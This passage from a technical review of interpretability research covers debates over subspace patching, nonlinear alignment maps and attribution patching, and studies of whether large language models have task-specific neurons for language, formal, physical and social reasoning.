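A related dispute concerns counterfactual ablation of a subspace, also called patching. Distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues' method for finding the subspace to copy, trains a rotation so that copying one subspace changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts.

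*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Its example is a network with hidden activations h = (x, 0, x) and output 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, the second is connected to the output but is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

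Suppose an analyst copies the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched vector is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h3 would have given the same output, but this patch left h3 unchanged and activated h2 through the variation in h1.

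Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences about one named person giving something to another. They learned a direction in the hidden units of one MLP for the order of the two names. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden units don't affect its output.

The model's preference for the right name was measured as the difference between the two names' scores. Copying all the MLP's hidden activations from a sentence with the names in the other order strengthened this preference by 8 per cent. Copying only the learned direction weakened it by 46.7 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output reduced this effect to 13.5 per cent. In the same test, the effect of a direction learned in the residual stream fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

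Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test can also reject a direction that the network uses. In the three-unit example, the direction of h3 is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculated that copying only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

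That figure depends on the length of the second part. If the analyst rescales it to length 1, the output is 5, as it is for the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h3. Either way, the test doesn't single out h3. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction play the role of h3. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

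The two groups also disagreed about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues considered the GPT-2 result a failure to find anything, because the patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection, noting that several components often contribute to one signal. The odds in favour of the right name were typically about 33 to 1. Weakening the preference by 46.7 per cent would reduce them to about 6 to 1, which is a large change even though the prediction stays the same.

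Wu and colleagues also criticise the second experiment, on factual knowledge, and this criticism is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction should be fitted to many examples and tested on different ones.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole layer or component, which needs no fitting. It proves that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP must therefore strengthen the preference by about 55 per cent to turn a weakening of 46.7 per cent into a strengthening of 8 per cent.

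Copying a learned part of the state can thus have a larger effect than copying the whole state, simply because the rest of the state opposes that part. Training that rewards larger effects tends to select such parts. In one small language model, copying a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared across the models they tested.

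### Why the map needs limits

Rotations can't represent every way in which a network might store information, so it is tempting to allow curved, nonlinear maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, the method can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

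- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- some setting of each layer's activations produces every possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers;
- the network performs the task correctly.

If every input produces unique hidden activations, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give that output. The map then does the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

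Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the same kind of sentence-completion task with Pythia language models of four sizes. With a nonlinear map, patches produced the algorithm's answer almost every time, even in untrained networks with random weights. The same map also gave a good match in two small trained models that couldn't do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and they roughly matched better when the model did the task better. The nonlinear map did badly on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, so there is strong reason to test any learned map on new material.

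Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also go wrong. They tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis by looking for a variable that makes a verb plural when its subject is a woman. Suppose one unit, g, is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones and has no effect on the verb. Another unit, n, makes the verb plural when it is above zero. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1.

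Copying a direction halfway between the two axes from a feminine sentence into a masculine one adds 1 to both units. This raises n to 0, which is not enough to make the verb plural. No other direction in this plane would raise n further, because a rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in g to n. A linear map does not have this limit, so it can convert the difference of 2 in g into an increase of 3 in n, which makes the verb plural.

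In a Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates produced this false rule much more strongly than a rotation alone. They also proved that rotations can produce such false variables, but only under stricter conditions.

Their second case tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one, and copying it changed the tens digit as predicted. However, when the researchers ablated both of the map's dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. They note that self-repair could hide some of the damage, but the model evidently didn't need this "carry" variable to add.

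## Are large language models modular?

Saha and colleagues could separate grammar from meaning in small language models by rotating a layer, but hardly at all by sorting its units into two groups. By contrast, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that, in much larger models, abilities such as grammar and arithmetic depend on largely different neurons (the hidden units of the model's MLPs).

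### Finding the neurons behind a task

Han and colleagues started from four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain, which support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. They assembled 46 tasks and assigned each to the network it would probably engage in a person. For many of the tasks, nobody has checked the assignments against brain recordings, so they are partly educated guesses.

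Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different right answers. For example, "The keys" should be followed by "are", and "The key" by "is". Other pairs change one number in a sum, or change "won the competition" to "lost the competition" in a question about how someone feels. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and came from four families. A model had to answer both inputs correctly in at least 60 per cent of a task's pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The analysis used only the pairs for which the model answered both inputs correctly.

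The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is counterfactual ablation, using its activation on the other half of the pair. The largest of the six models has about 2.5 million neurons, so this would take 2.5 million runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the preference for the original answer over the alternative changes per unit change in the neuron's activation. A single backward pass computes it for every neuron. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on "The keys" and 0.5 on "The key", and its gradient is 0.4, its attribution is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. If a neuron responds strongly to plurals but has no influence on the verb, its gradient is zero and its attribution is also zero, so the method avoids the main weakness of selectivity.

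The formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation. Suppose the preference equals the neuron's activation up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the alternative. Swapping the activation lowers the preference by 1. The gradient is 0 at an activation of 3 and 1 at an activation of 0, so the estimated drop is 0 or 3, depending on where the analyst takes the gradient.

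Such errors can be large. For connections between parts of a model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak relationship between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates typically about twice the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) describes important components that the method misses, for example because positive and negative effects cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a score for flagging unreliable estimates.

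Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ablated these neurons, which guards against overestimates but can't find neurons that the formula missed.

### Overlap and damage

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Because the lists are equally long, this means two tasks share about 23 per cent of their top neurons within a domain and about 6 per cent across domains. Even two tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons. But tasks in different domains still share more than they would by chance, since random lists of this length would have an overlap of only 0.05 per cent.

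For the ablations, they took the top neurons of one task and set these neurons to their counterfactual values while the model performed another task. They never ablated a task's own top neurons while the model performed that task, because a loss of accuracy would be expected. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains.

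| | Language | Formal | Physical | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Overlap within the domain (%) | 9.9 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Overlap with other domains (%) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Loss on the domain's tasks from ablating its own neurons (points) | 20.4 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| Loss on other domains' tasks from ablating its neurons (points) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
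| Loss on the domain's tasks from ablating other domains' neurons (points) | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The evidence for separate social neurons is weaker. The difference in overlap was statistically significant, but the difference in damage was not significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

Formal reasoning heavily influences the overall averages because it supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Some of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words.

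In all six models, ablation within a domain did at least six times as much damage as ablation across domains. All four sets of neurons lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, so the separation is between neurons in the same layers rather than between regions of the model. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers.

### Could the tasks have created the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so a model that only detected the topic might use the same neurons for them. Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, ranging from counts of shared words to a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. When they sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best prompt measure reached 0.39.

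Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. But this effect was much smaller when the researchers measured similarity with the sentence model (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similarity in the prompts' meaning may therefore account for part of the overlap.

These checks compared the prompts but not the answers, which are numbers for sums and emotion words for questions about feelings. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the position just before the answer, so some shared neurons may simply promote a certain kind of word.

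They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that can do the language tasks but not the others. It got both halves right on 77 per cent of the language pairs but on only 3 to 9 per cent of the rest, which is far below chance because it tended to pick the same answer for both halves. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them, but the ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks. The standardised difference was 0.37 with all the tasks and 0.17 without language, compared with at least 0.68 in each large model.

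This makes it unlikely that the datasets alone produced the pattern in the large models. It's weaker evidence that models develop separate neurons when they gain the ability to reason, because GPT-2 is also far smaller and wasn't trained to follow instructions. And if a model barely distinguishes the halves of a pair, the attribution scores are mostly noise, which would hide any grouping that existed.

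The choice of ablation affects the size of the accuracy loss more than its pattern. In Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy within a domain by between 5.6 and 32.9 points. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages or with zero lowered it by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, though this was still more than the loss across domains. A counterfactual value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while an average mostly removes the neuron's contribution. The large losses therefore show that these neurons can steer the answer, but the small ones suggest that the model can often answer correctly without them.

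### Localizers find a different kind of language unit

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a localizer that compares sentences with strings of non-words, and it picks out units with a broader role. Ablating the top 1 per cent of them could destroy a model's ability to write. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing random units. When it lost its language units instead, it repeated the word "fool".

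The selected units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language network. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonsense. They also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

The search for reasoning units succeeded in only three models. It relied on a single test of whether damaging a network for demanding problems hurts performance most on the hardest of 4,914 mathematics questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters and that specialisation might emerge in larger ones.

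They also write that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words, because it no longer understands the question. Yet when Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, accuracy in the other domains fell by less than half a point. The two methods select neurons by different criteria. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for every well-formed sentence and 0 for non-words. It will rank near the top in a comparison of sentences with non-words. In a minimal pair, both sentences are well-formed, so the neuron's activation is 10 for both. Its attribution is therefore zero, and counterfactual ablation would leave its activation unchanged.

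Minimal pairs thus cancel out any processing that both halves need, including most of the processing involved in reading the question. The low damage across domains shows that reasoning doesn't depend on the neurons that distinguish "keys" from "key", but not that reasoning can happen without language processing or that the domains share little computation overall.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle suggest that outlier neurons explain the drastic effects of localizer ablations. These neurons can have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing them with less numerical precision is enough to severely damage a model's performance. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle add that even a well-chosen ablation shows only that the ablated units are necessary, and can miss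 other necessary units.

### Circuits with little overlap

They instead looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components (attention heads and whole MLPs) that are enough to perform a task. They ranked connections with a refined form of attribution patching, which averages the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs. They then kept the smallest number of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when all the other connections carried signals from the altered input.

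They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks, including verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, tested "formal" competence, which means getting the form of language right. The others tested "functional" competence, with tasks such as tracking which object is in which box or naming a country's capital.

If the model had a separate network for language, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with one another and little with the circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 across the two groups. Every circuit included all the MLPs, which formed a shared backbone. Excluding that backbone from the comparison lowered the median overlap between tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10.

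A second measure gave more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle ran one task using only another task's circuit and scored the result on a scale where 0 is the performance on altered inputs and 1 is the performance of the whole model. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other between formal and functional tasks. Formal tasks also clustered together on this measure, more clearly when the circuits consisted of components or single neurons. But a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another.

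Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that how task-specific a circuit appears depends on the units chosen. They looked for circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, first among whole components and then among MLP neurons. With one method of ranking components, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy far more than ablating any other task's circuit.

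The neuron circuits were less stable than the component circuits, however. Li and Subramani listed the top 10 per cent of neurons for each example, then kept those that appeared in the lists for at least half of a task's examples. These made up a median of 3.9 per cent of each example's list, compared with 88.6 per cent for components. Han and colleagues combined scores over all of a task's pairs, so their lists could include many neurons that matter for only some pairs.

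### Why do neurons separate here but not in the subspace work?

The most important difference between the studies may be what they compared. Han and colleagues treat grammar, word forms and word meanings as one domain, so they never test syntax against semantics. Saha and colleagues look for a division within that domain. They note that brain imaging hasn't found a reliable division between syntax and word meaning at the level of single voxels either. Both results could be right, since a model might have separate neurons for language and arithmetic but process syntax and semantics in the same neurons.

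Nobody has tested this explanation by applying both methods to the same tasks. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) comes closest. It compared two kinds of division in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and counted a neuron as selective if its average activity for one of four categories was more than 60 per cent of the total across all four.

For English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1 per cent of neurons passed. Silencing the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for one category raised the prediction error on that category at least 37 times as much as on the others. For four groups of academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons passed, although a decoder could identify the subject with over 85 per cent accuracy. Silencing the neurons most selective for a subject harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on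 the others.

So breadth alone is not enough to give a category separate neurons, because biology and history are broad too. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training text itself divides into different tokens, as it does for Chinese and code. That rule does not easily explain why physical and social reasoning are separate, since both sets of tasks are in English. Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. Neither group tested its explanation by changing how a model was trained. The studies do agree about code and mathematics. Silencing the neurons for code lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 16 to 24 points more than silencing random neurons did, which supports placing the two in the same domain.

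A second possible explanation is that Han and colleagues looked only at the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. They tested this by varying the cutoff. In the table, the overlaps are averages over the six models and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Loss within domains (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
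| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The separation remains significant at every cutoff but becomes much weaker as the lists get longer. At a cutoff of 5 per cent, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but random lists of this length would overlap by only 2.6 per cent, so most of the sharing across domains is not due to chance. The cutoff may also help explain why Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found no clear division by overlap, since their neuron circuits contained a much larger share of each model. No one has tested whether syntax and semantics would separate among only the most important neurons.

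Model size is a third candidate. Saha and colleagues used models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while the smallest model in the main analysis by Han and colleagues had 24 billion. But the separation did not grow with size among the six large models. The 24-billion and 70-billion models had the same ratio of overlaps, 3.5, and one of the 32-billion models had the highest, 5.9. Li and Subramani, and Armstrong and colleagues, also found that neurons can be specific to a task or a language in models of a few billion parameters. A proper test would need models that differ only in size, and none of these studies compares such models on the four domains.

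The studies also use different definitions of a unit. Han and colleagues examined the hidden units inside MLPs, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. Saha and colleagues used a layer's output vector, averaged over the words in a sentence, and Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle used the numbers in each component's output. Functions may correspond to individual units more readily when each unit has its own nonlinearity. In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, the type of nonlinearity strongly affected how well units separated. This explanation is untested in language models, but an analyst could test it by running the same minimal pairs on units with and without their own nonlinearity.

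### The other 99.9 per cent

The neurons below the 0.1 per cent cutoff also matter, since extending the ablation to the top 5 per cent more than doubled the loss within domains. Han and colleagues did not ablate everything except the selected neurons, so we don't know whether those neurons are enough to perform a task, or how much of the remainder a task needs. They also scored no attention heads, and scored neurons only at the last position before the answer. They could therefore have missed a neuron that matters earlier in the question, such as one that detects the plural in "keys".

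The list also doesn't show how the selected neurons compute. For the sum 86 + 15, one neuron might respond to the last digits, another to the rough size of the total, and a third might only make the answer more likely, yet all three could have the same attribution score. The analysis doesn't trace connections between the neurons either. Han and colleagues leave to future work how a model's language system passes information to the neurons it uses for reasoning.
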